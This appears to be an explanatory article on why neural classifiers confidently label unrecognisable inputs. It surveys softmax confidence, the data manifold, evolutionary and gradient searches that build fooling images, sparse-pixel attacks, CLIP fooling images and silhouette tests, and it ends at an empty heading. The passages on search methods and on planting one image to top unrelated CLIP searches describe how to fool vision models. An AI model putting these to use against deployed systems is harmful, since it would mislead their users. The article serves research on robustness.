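# Why neural classifiers give confident labels to inputs no person would recognise

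## What does it mean for a classifier to be confident about an input that shows nothing?

A neural classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is a network of simple arithmetic units, and its makers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, over many labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Such classifiers do well on new examples of the same kinds of thing, but they also accept inputs that people apparently would not. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced images resembling television static that a well-known network labelled as animals and objects with near certainty. How odd that is depends on what the confidence figure measures, which is less than the word "confidence" suggests.

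### From pixels to confidence

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). It stores sound as a list of pressure readings, often 16,000 a second for speech. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. Near the end, the network produces a shorter list of numbers called features. It then calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit, by adding up the features using that class's own weights.

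Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the value for class i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The class with the largest value becomes the label, and that value is the confidence. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and an image produces the logits 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the confidence in "cat" is 148.4 / 158.5, or 93.6%. The first row below shows this example, and the other rows use different logits.

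| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| −5, −8, −9 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5, −1, −2 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Subtracting 10 from every logit does not change the predicted probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) concludes that training therefore puts no pressure on the network to tie the logits' overall level to anything in the image. An input with a low logit for every class can thus be labelled "cat" with high confidence, provided its logit for cat is higher than the rest.

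Adding 3 to the cat logit raises the probability of "cat" from 93.6% to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence errors to this fast growth of the exponential. The last row reaches the same 99.7% by leaving the cat logit at 5 and lowering the other two. So higher confidence in "cat" doesn't necessarily mean that the image has more of whatever raises the cat logit.

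A confidence of 93.6% also does not mean that the label has a 93.6% chance of being right. That holds only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened in modern networks even as their error rates fell. The gap between confidence and accuracy appears even on ordinary inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the test images that the networks got wrong, their mean confidence was still 86% and 80% respectively.

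### Why "none of these" is not among the answers

When the three-class network is given a photograph of a teapot, which belongs to none of its classes, its three outputs must still sum to one. At least one of them is therefore a third or more, and the network returns a label. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a study of radio signals, points out that forcing the values to sum to one makes sense only if the listed classes cover every possibility.

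The nearest output to "none of these" is a flat result, such as a third for each of three classes, but a flat result can also mean that the input lies between classes. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) separates these two reasons for doubt. A digit network should be unsure about a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 because the classes overlap there (*aleatoric* uncertainty). It should also be unsure about a picture of a shirt because nothing in its training bears on shirts (*epistemic* uncertainty). Training on digits teaches the softmax layer about overlap between digits, but it includes no shirts, so it never penalises a confident answer about one.

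One possible fix is a confidence threshold. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) describes a classifier that identifies surroundings from sound recordings and outputs "unknown" whenever its highest softmax value falls below a set level. This works only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs get low confidence, and an input built to score 99% would still get a label. Another possible fix is to add an "other" class. Bendale and Boult (2015) object in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that nobody can train on every possible example from outside the known classes, so the new class covers only the unknowns its makers thought of.

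Confidence can still help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues point out that it separates familiar from unfamiliar natural images moderately well. Across datasets and network designs, they found that a randomly drawn familiar image had a 75% to 99% chance of getting higher confidence than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. Even a network that is very confident about meaningless inputs can make this distinction. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network gave random Gaussian noise a mean confidence of 91%, though the noise contained no digits, yet real digits outranked the noise about 90% of the time because their confidence was mostly higher still. But softmax doesn't guarantee this separation, and for one common family of networks there is a proof that scaling an input up far enough drives confidence as high as one likes.

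### Input space and the data manifold

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each list is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, the network's input space. Each value has 256 possible levels, so the space contains 256 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with about 7,400 digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 of them. Setting the values at random produces static, and someone could keep doing so for the age of the universe without producing a recognisable picture of a horse.

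Natural images occupy a very thin region of this space, usually called the data manifold. A manifold is a generalised surface, such as a crumpled sheet of paper, which is two-dimensional even though it sits in three-dimensional space. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) examines a case where the surface is known exactly, using a collection of 64-by-64 greyscale pictures of simple shapes, one of them a heart. Each picture has 4,096 values, but the heart varies only in size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The heart pictures therefore form a four-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space. Moving off that surface in almost any direction produces an image that is no longer a clean heart.

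Nobody has a list of the things that vary across photographs, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. On a surface of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows roughly as r to the power d, so researchers can estimate d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to estimate that CIFAR-10 has 13 to 26 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours are counted. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the estimate is 26 to 43, compared with 150,528 values per image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures single classes of CIFAR-10 and finds about 10 dimensions by one method and about 20 by another.

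These figures are rough. Pope and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis controversial, and Koulakis and Seibold note that the geometry of real datasets can be estimated only coarsely. The region may not be smooth, and it may be thicker in some places than others. Still, it is hard to doubt the weaker claim that natural images are a vanishingly small fraction of all images, and the problem arises even if only that claim is true. Training corrects the network's outputs at and around points in that thin region. But the network computes an output for any list of 3,072 numbers, so the same weights also determine a label and a confidence for every off-manifold input, where no example ever corrected them.

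### Four ways to be wrong

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares a classifier with an ideal labeller, represented by a panel of people. The labeller can choose any class on the list or, if none fits, put the input in a "garbage class". The classifier has no garbage class, so it must choose from the list. This difference lets us distinguish four cases.

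An **ordinary mistake** is a wrong label on a natural input that belongs to one of the classifier's classes, such as a hurried 4 that a digit network labels 9. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network made such mistakes on 1.7% of its test images.

An **adversarial example** also belongs to a listed class, and people recognise it easily, but someone has altered it slightly to change the model's label. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark that a network labels "scuba diver" after nearly invisible changes to its pixels. For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues use the customary limit, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8/255 of its full range.

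A **natural input from an unlisted class** is a real photograph of something that is not on the classifier's list of classes. In Bendale and Boult's example, the network labels a picture of rocks "baseball", although people can easily see that it shows rocks.

A **fooling input** is one that the model confidently assigns to a class and that people would not assign to it. The images of Nguyen and colleagues include another "baseball", an artificial pattern with red stitching on a white background and no ball. By this definition the rocks would also qualify if the confidence were high enough, and Tramèr's scheme puts both pictures in the garbage class. The literature still distinguishes them, with good reason. The rocks lie on or near the manifold of natural images, and a longer list of object classes would cover them, which is not true of static.

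### Two opposite faults

Adversarial examples show that a network can react to changes people ignore. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that the same networks also ignore changes people notice, a fault they call excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but excessively invariant models still labelled it 3.

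The altered image in that example still shows something. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs until they no longer did, with changes up to the size of the image content itself, while keeping the network's original label. The objects became coloured noise, but the network's confidence stayed at about 1.0.

Fooling inputs involve both faults. A network that labels a particular patch of static a lion is failing to respond to the absence of the lion, which is the second fault. It can also give quite different labels to two patches of static that look the same to a person, because it is responding to detail that people disregard, which is the first fault.

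### How to search for such an input

Random static rarely gets a chosen label with very high confidence, so researchers search for static that does. The most common method is gradient ascent on the input. During training, a procedure called back-propagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, and the weights are adjusted to reduce it. Gradient ascent on the input uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of uniform random noise and pick a class. They compute how the logarithm of the confidence in that class would change with each of the image's 3,072 values, shift every value slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, and clip any value that has left the permitted range. They repeat these steps until confidence passes 90%.

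The resulting image depends on whether one maximises the class's confidence or its logit. The slope of the log-confidence is the slope of the chosen class's logit minus the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their softmax values. Some of each step may therefore go into lowering the logits of rival classes, as in the last row of the table above. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted pictures of what a network had learned about a class, so they maximised the logit instead, with a penalty on large pixel values. Maximising the confidence gave pictures that showed the class less clearly. Neither method has a term that rewards an image for looking like the class to a person, so any recognisable result comes from what the network's scores happen to depend on.

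### A claim about people

Half of the definition of a fooling input is that people would not assign it to that class, which is a claim about human perception. Nguyen and colleagues relied on judgement for their own images. They wrote that a person who did not know the label would not come up with it, but granted that people who are told the label can often see what the network responded to, such as the stitching on the baseball. Borji observes that later work on heavily altered images, including Borji's own, also assumed a gap between people and models without measuring it. The 2026 paper begins to measure it with a pilot of five people.

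This kind of judgement can mislead. In the first experiment of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people looked at 48 fooling images and chose between the machine's label and a label drawn at random from the other images. They preferred the machine's label for 45 of the 48, and 98% of the participants chose it more often than chance would predict. But the images had patterns rather than random static, and the task was easy. A person can pick "baseball" over "remote control" from a hint of stitching, without thinking that the picture shows a baseball. Naming the image unaided is a much harder test. Borji's design uses a list of classes with "cannot tell" at the end, which comes closest to offering the option that the classifier lacks.

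## How were unrecognisable images with near-certain labels first made, and do they still work?

Nguyen and colleagues were trying to generate recognisable pictures of a network's classes, using the network's own confidence to guide the search. The search mostly produced static and abstract patterns, many of which the network labelled with more than 99% confidence. Researchers have since repeated the experiment on newer networks, and such images are still easy to make, in one case easier than in 2015.

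### An image for every class

The 2015 study used two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. LeNet, a small digit classifier trained on MNIST, mislabelled 0.94% of its test digits. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, ranked the wrong class first for 42.6% of test photographs.

The main search method was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of images, makes randomly altered copies of some of them, and retains the copies that score better. It needs only the network's outputs, whereas gradient ascent needs the weights. Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, alters it, and runs the result through the network. If the altered image gets a higher confidence for any class than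 that class's current image, it replaces that image. A descendant of the best "lizard" can therefore become the best "starfish", and one run searches for all 1,000 classes at once.

The researchers stored the images in two ways. The *direct encoding* stores each pixel separately, as one grey level in the 28 by 28 pixel digit images, or as a hue, saturation and brightness in the 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images. The search starts from random noise. Each number has a 10% chance of changing, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations (rounds of the search). Each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, so the images tend to keep looking like static.

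The *indirect encoding* uses a second, much smaller network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and returns a colour. Evolution alters the CPPN instead of the pixels, so one mutation can change the whole picture. The CPPN's units apply simple functions that produce regular designs. A Gaussian function of x has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, which makes the image symmetrical. A sine function of y repeats the same bands down the image.

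CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Visitors to PicBreeder, a website where people evolve CPPN images by picking the ones they like, had bred pictures of objects that an ImageNet network often labelled much as their breeders did. The encoding alone therefore doesn't explain why the images were unrecognisable when the network guided the evolution.

### Digits, then photographs

Within 50 generations, each run with the direct encoding had produced unrecognisable images that LeNet labelled with 99.99% confidence, for every digit from 0 to 9. The CPPN images reached the same confidence after only a few generations. These images had some regularities. Those labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

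Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the MNIST network was easy to fool because it might have overfit its 60,000 training images, so they repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a larger dataset. With the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

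*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the network's confidence on 50,000 real ImageNet photographs. The median was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for photographs the network labelled correctly, both below the evolved patterns' median of 88.11%. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the evolved patterns would therefore have rejected more than half of the correctly labelled photographs too.

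Images evolved for dog and cat classes were a partial exception and got low confidence. ImageNet has many breeds of each, and Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network may have overfitted dogs and cats less because it had more training images of them in total. Alternatively, an image that raises the logit for one breed of spaniel probably raises it for other spaniels too, so softmax divides the confidence among them. The first explanation suggests that more data would help and the second that more classes would, but the experiment did not distinguish between them.

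The researchers made a third kind of image by gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and adjusting the pixels until confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable. When they added a penalty on large pixel values, the images showed more features of the class, such as parts of a dog's face, and confidence still averaged 98.6%.

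### What the evolved patterns contain

The images were surprisingly varied, with separate runs producing different patterns for the same class. Within a run, related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often got similar patterns. Evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and each class evidently has many.

Many of the CPPN images repeat one element. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to see whether the network responded to them. In many images confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of an object's overall structure, because a network that had learned the structure should be less confident when a picture contains many pairs of fox ears. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't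 establish it, because a network could respond to structure in photographs and still add up repeated features when no structure is present.

If the patterns contain features that networks generally learn, a second network should give them the same labels. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images on one and showed them to the other. For ImageNet, the two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, where random guessing would give 0.1%. But both networks gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

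Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a later and more accurate network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. So part of what evolution exploits is common to many networks, but the near-certainty depends largely on the particular network used to evolve the images.

This suggests a defence in which the confidence of several networks is averaged, so that an image has to satisfy them all. The researchers tried it with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%. Averaging made the search harder but didn't stop it, although AlexNet and CaffeNet have nearly the same design.

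Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was that a classifier learns to separate classes but doesn't learn how likely an input is to occur.

### The same searches on later networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a much deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. They first used the 2015 settings, then allowed 50,000 queries per class, where a query is one image passed through the network. They also tried their own simpler method, SPOOF, which starts with a black image, sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random level, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises.

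The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN patterns | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

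With the original settings, AlexNet's figures are close to those of 2015, when the direct encoding seemed to fail on most ImageNet classes. With about six times as many queries, AlexNet's median confidence for this encoding rises from 25.9% to 99.9%, so the 2015 search had mostly stopped too early. The low 2015 figures are therefore weak evidence that a large training set protects a network.

The vision transformer was the easiest to fool with static, with a median confidence of 95.1% under the original settings. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either evolutionary search, but SPOOF still raised its median to 98.0%. SPOOF's mean confidence was only 75.4% on AlexNet and 79.5% on ResNet-50, so it failed on a fair number of classes despite the high medians. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.4%.

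The ViT-B/16 design dates from 2020, so Gupta and colleagues are generous in calling it arguably the state of the art, even for 2025. Their results show that two major changes in network design did not remove the problem, but don't cover the largest recent vision models.

There is less evidence for other small networks. *Fitted Learning* (2016) trained a second network to generate images that a digit classifier would accept, and it succeeded for every digit. The classifier also confidently labelled random noise as an 8 more than 60% of the time. A classifier with a redesigned output layer never accepted the random noise, and the generator's success against it varied from digit to digit. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, also trained a generator. They show images that small convolutional networks labelled with near certainty,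 using four datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they give confidence values only for example images and report no success rates.

Later results for gradient ascent are more mixed. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes two acceptable outcomes when someone adjusts noise to maximise a network's confidence in a class. Either the confidence stays low or the noise comes to resemble the class. Neither happened with ordinary networks in the 2015 study.

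Maximising a class score on an ordinary network generally produces a grainy version of the starting image. Researchers got a different result on networks with adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered inputs paired with their correct labels. There, the images strikingly resembled the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, later found the same effect in networks made robust by another method, randomised smoothing.

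Adversarial training does not guarantee recognisable images, however. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point to earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which researchers searched for images that two networks confidently labelled differently. When both networks had adversarial training, people often could not recognise the images. Reznik and colleagues consider such images a less direct test of whether networks and people draw the same boundaries between classes, since a classifier learns to tell objects apart and not necessarily to tell objects from non-objects. This objection is fair, but it also implies that ordinary training does not teach classifiers to tell objects from non-objects.

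### Nearly blank images

The CPPN images contain hints of their classes, so one could argue that the network is reacting to real features of those classes. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki addressed this objection in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (2020), using single-colour images with a few altered pixels, which they call sparse fooling images.

A simple case shows why a few pixels can be enough. Take a two-class classifier whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, with no constant term. A completely black image has the value 0 everywhere, so both logits are 0 and the confidence is 50%. Let δᵢ be the first class's weight for pixel i minus the second class's weight for it. Raising pixel i to full brightness, 255, then adds 255 × δᵢ to the difference between the logits. A confidence of M requires a difference of ln(M / (1 − M)), which is about 2.2 for 90%. So k bright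 pixels are enough whenever

255 × (sum of the k largest δᵢ) ≥ 2.2.

The chosen weight differences need to total only about 0.009. Kumano and colleagues proved similar conditions for a network with one hidden layer and for another simple kind of classifier, but they relied on experiments for deep networks.

They searched with another evolutionary method, which adjusts the positions and colours of the altered pixels. VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, gave an entirely black image 0% confidence for "plane". Changing five of its 1,024 pixels raised that to 99%, and five pixels were enough for the other nine classes too. But on a blue background, even 125 altered pixels left the confidence in "car" at 0%, though a different method, which used the network's weights, did produce blue "car" images.

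Kumano and colleagues also found that sparse images and real photographs of the same class had similar features in VGG16's second-to-last layer, although they looked almost nothing alike. They attributed this partly to max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area of the image and so discards its exact position. In their comparison on digits and clothing, a convolutional network with max pooling accepted sparse images more consistently than the same network without it.

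Their method almost never worked on ImageNet with five pixels, which make up only 0.01% of an image at ResNet-50's input size. A longer search with ten pixels did produce a grey image that ResNet-50 labelled a centipede with 91% confidence. SPOOF succeeded by allowing more pixels, though still very few, with a median of 1.25% of the image for ResNet-50, 2.35% for AlexNet and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. Gupta and colleagues did not test people on these images, but it seems unlikely that images more than 96% black could contain hidden likenesses of most of 1,000 objects.

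### A case where the right answer is known

In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) removed the need for human judgement by using Avida, a simulated world of short computer programs, some of which can copy themselves. An earlier exhaustive search of the about 5.43 trillion possible nine-instruction programs had found that 36,171 replicate. A classifier trained on most of the replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators reached 99.97% accuracy on test programs.

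The researchers then started with a random or uniform program, changed one instruction at a time, and kept each change that raised the classifier's confidence. All 1,560 runs reached 100% confidence within 150 queries, and none of the resulting programs replicated. Most differed from the nearest real replicator by three or four instructions, so they are more like replicators with a few errors than like random noise.

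The classifier wrongly accepted only two of the 3,618 non-replicators in the test. At that rate, it would wrongly accept roughly three billion programs across the whole space, which contains only 36,171 true replicators. This problem was hard to see from the test because half of the test programs were replicators, whereas almost none of the programs in the whole space are. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but false acceptances would far outnumber correct ones even if the true rate were much lower.

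Gupta and Adami obtained similar results with six other kinds of classifier, including transformers and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were slightly more resistant. These results show that the weakness is not limited to deep networks or to images. The researchers conclude that all machine learning methods share it, but tests of seven kinds of classifier on one problem cannot establish that.

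### Retraining with a "fooling" class

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by putting fooling images in a class of their own and retraining. For the digit network, they added 6,000 CPPN images as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved fresh images against it, added 1,000 of those, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. Each network learned to recognise the earlier fooling images, but evolution still produced new ones that fooled it. Median confidence in the new images was 72.5% for one network and 76.1% for another, but above 97% for the rest. It was 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of that network's training set.

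The ImageNet result was different. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and trained a new network. This single round cut the median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network can tell CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits.

A further check supports their guess and shows a weakness in the defence. They gave the retrained network 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had learned to identify the style of CPPN pictures, whether or not they showed an object.

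Later attempts had the same limitation. Kumano and colleagues retrained VGG16 four times on sparse fooling images with black backgrounds. Each retrained network recognised all the held-out examples from earlier rounds, and the success rate of new attacks fell unevenly from 99% to 19%. When they switched to white backgrounds, it returned to 99%.

Gupta and colleagues retrained their three networks with an extra class containing 10,000 fooling images. This clearly worked only for ResNet-50 on directly encoded images, where median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. For CPPN images on AlexNet, the test closest to the 2015 one, it fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. SPOOF, allowed three times as many queries as before, still exceeded 97% confidence on every network.

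These results may not contradict the 2015 ImageNet finding, because the procedures differed. Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network on the enlarged dataset, whereas Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer and left the features unchanged. If the fooling images already produced features like those of real photographs, a new final layer would have had little basis for telling the two apart. Gupta and colleagues therefore showed that retraining the final layer does little, but their experiment does not establish their broader conclusion that retraining offers no meaningful protection.

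### One image for many captions

Image-text models such as CLIP have no fixed list of classes. CLIP turns an image and a caption each into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and scores the match by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The maximum score is 1, but well-matched pairs usually score about 0.3.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many captions better than real pictures do. At each step their method finds the caption with the lowest score and changes the image to raise it, so that no caption falls behind. They searched in three ways:

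- gradient ascent from random noise;
- an evolutionary search that works through an image generator and needs no access to CLIP's weights;
- gradient ascent from an ordinary picture, with each colour value allowed to move by up to 15 of its 255 levels.

The first two produced unrecognisable images. The third left the original picture visible with some odd texture, so people would see a picture unrelated to the captions.

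In one test the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. The real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own captions, while the image made from noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten. In another test, Freiberger and colleagues targeted 25 ImageNet classes and compared each fooling image with the real validation photographs of those classes. The image made from noise outscored 99.92% of the photographs, the evolved one 97.92%, and the altered picture 99.76%. On the other 975 classes, whose captions the search had never used, the three images still outscored between 74% and 89% of real photographs on average.

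This failure is different from a confident label. If an image scores about 0.55 with each of ten captions, a softmax over those scores would be fairly flat, so there is no strong reason to choose one caption. The harm arises when a search engine ranks images for a given caption, because one planted image could come top for many unrelated searches.

Other models had the same weakness to varying degrees. Images made in the third way clearly outscored real photographs on BLIP and SigLIP, two later image-text models. On a version of CLIP with a convolutional image network, they scored only as high as the photographs.

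Freiberger and colleagues trace the problem to the *modality gap*, the tendency of the lists of numbers CLIP produces for images and for captions to occupy separate regions. Because real photographs can align with their captions only up to a point, an off-manifold image can align better. To test this, they shifted the two regions closer together, by an amount chosen to preserve most of CLIP's accuracy. The existing fooling images then outscored at most 3.2% of real photographs. New images made against the shifted model outscored 39% to 63%, still well below the original figures. The gap therefore seems to explain much of the weakness, but not all of it.

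They also tried two defences that involved training. In the first, a separate classifier detected fooling images made from ordinary pictures. It was 99.01% accurate, but its test images came from the same process as its training images. In the second, they retrained CLIP to match noise and fooling images with a special "off-manifold" caption, updating the fooling image as training went on. The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but when the researchers ran the search again, the new image scored about as well as real photographs.

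## Do classifiers accept the right parts in the wrong arrangement, or mere fragments?

Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns did not show whether networks ignore how an object's parts fit together. A more direct test is to take a picture of a real object and either rearrange its parts or remove most of it.

A *recombined input* has real parts or textures of a class in an arrangement the class never has. It is not always a fooling input, because people can sometimes recognise the class too. For example, if people can recognise a bear from the loose pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, a network that labels the pieces "bear" agrees with them. However, some well-known experiments on recombined inputs measured only networks and did not test whether people recognised the inputs.

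### Animals cut in half and rejoined

Baker and Elder used silhouettes of animals in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). A silhouette has no fur, eyes or colour, so only the outline can identify the animal. Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, describes how Baker and Elder altered the silhouettes. For the *fragmented* version, they cut the animal in two horizontally, flipped the top half left to right and shifted it sideways, so the halves touched but did not line up. For the *Frankenstein* version, they moved the flipped half back into line, which made the outline continuous again. A bear seen from the side would now have its head above its hind legs. The outline keeps nearly all its curves and corners, but their positions relative to each other have changed.

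People recognised the Frankenstein animals significantly less well than the intact ones. The deep convolutional networks were not confused by them, according to *Study: Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (York University, 2022). Baker and Elder also tried networks trained or designed to be more like the brain, but these were no more sensitive to the arrangement. None of the networks accurately predicted people's answers trial by trial. Elder guessed that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming objects.

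Baker, Lu and colleagues had earlier found similar evidence in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). Disrupting the overall shape of silhouettes cut people's accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. The networks also often misidentified circles made of small corners and squares made of small curves, which keep the overall shape but have the wrong local outline.

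The Frankenstein cut makes some animals much harder for people to recognise than others. When Samet tested people on intact and rejoined silhouettes, with nine possible answers, accuracy fell by between 23% and 50% for some animals but by an average of only 1.4% for others. Symmetry may be one reason. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing. A network that gives both versions the same label is therefore making a mistake only where people's answers change.

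The networks were sensitive to some changes of position. Turning the silhouettes upside down impaired the networks' performance more than people's. Samet suggests that the networks relied on curves at particular places in the image, which inversion badly disrupts.

### A classifier that only adds up patches

A network can ignore how the parts of an image are arranged and still classify photographs well. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built one in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They called it BagNet, after an older method called "bag of features", which counts the local features in an image as one might count the words in a document without regard to their order.

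BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-50 has many filters that combine each position with its immediate neighbours, so after enough layers a single unit depends on a large part of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of these filters with ones that cover a single position. This limits each unit to a square patch of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covers about 2% of the picture.

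The network calculates 2,048 features for each patch and uses them to give that patch a logit for each class. It then averages each class's logits over all the patches and applies softmax to the averages. Suppose an image of a bicycle has just four non-overlapping patches and the network has three classes.

| Patch | Bicycle | Car | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Back wheel | 8 | 5 | 0 |
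| Frame | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Background | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

Softmax turns the averages 5, 2 and 1 into 93.6% confidence in "bicycle". After the patches are shuffled, the scores in the bicycle column might be 0, 8, 4 and 8 from top to bottom, but they still add up to 20 and average 5. The other columns also keep their averages, so neither the label nor the confidence can change.

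If two more wheels replace the frame and the background, the averages become 8, 5 and 0, and the confidence in "bicycle" rises to 95.2%. The classifier is therefore slightly more confident about four loose wheels than about a bicycle. Brendel and Bethge give a similar example with five wheels. Adding up evidence in this way would also explain why extra copies of an element raised confidence in the evolved patterns.

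Despite this restriction, BagNet did well on ordinary photographs. With 33-pixel patches, it ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The patches that contributed most often showed parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak. But for the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera.

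BagNet shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs correctly, at least by this generous measure, without any information about how parts are arranged over distances greater than 33 pixels. It doesn't show that ordinary networks do the same, because their design lets them use the whole image.

### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNet?

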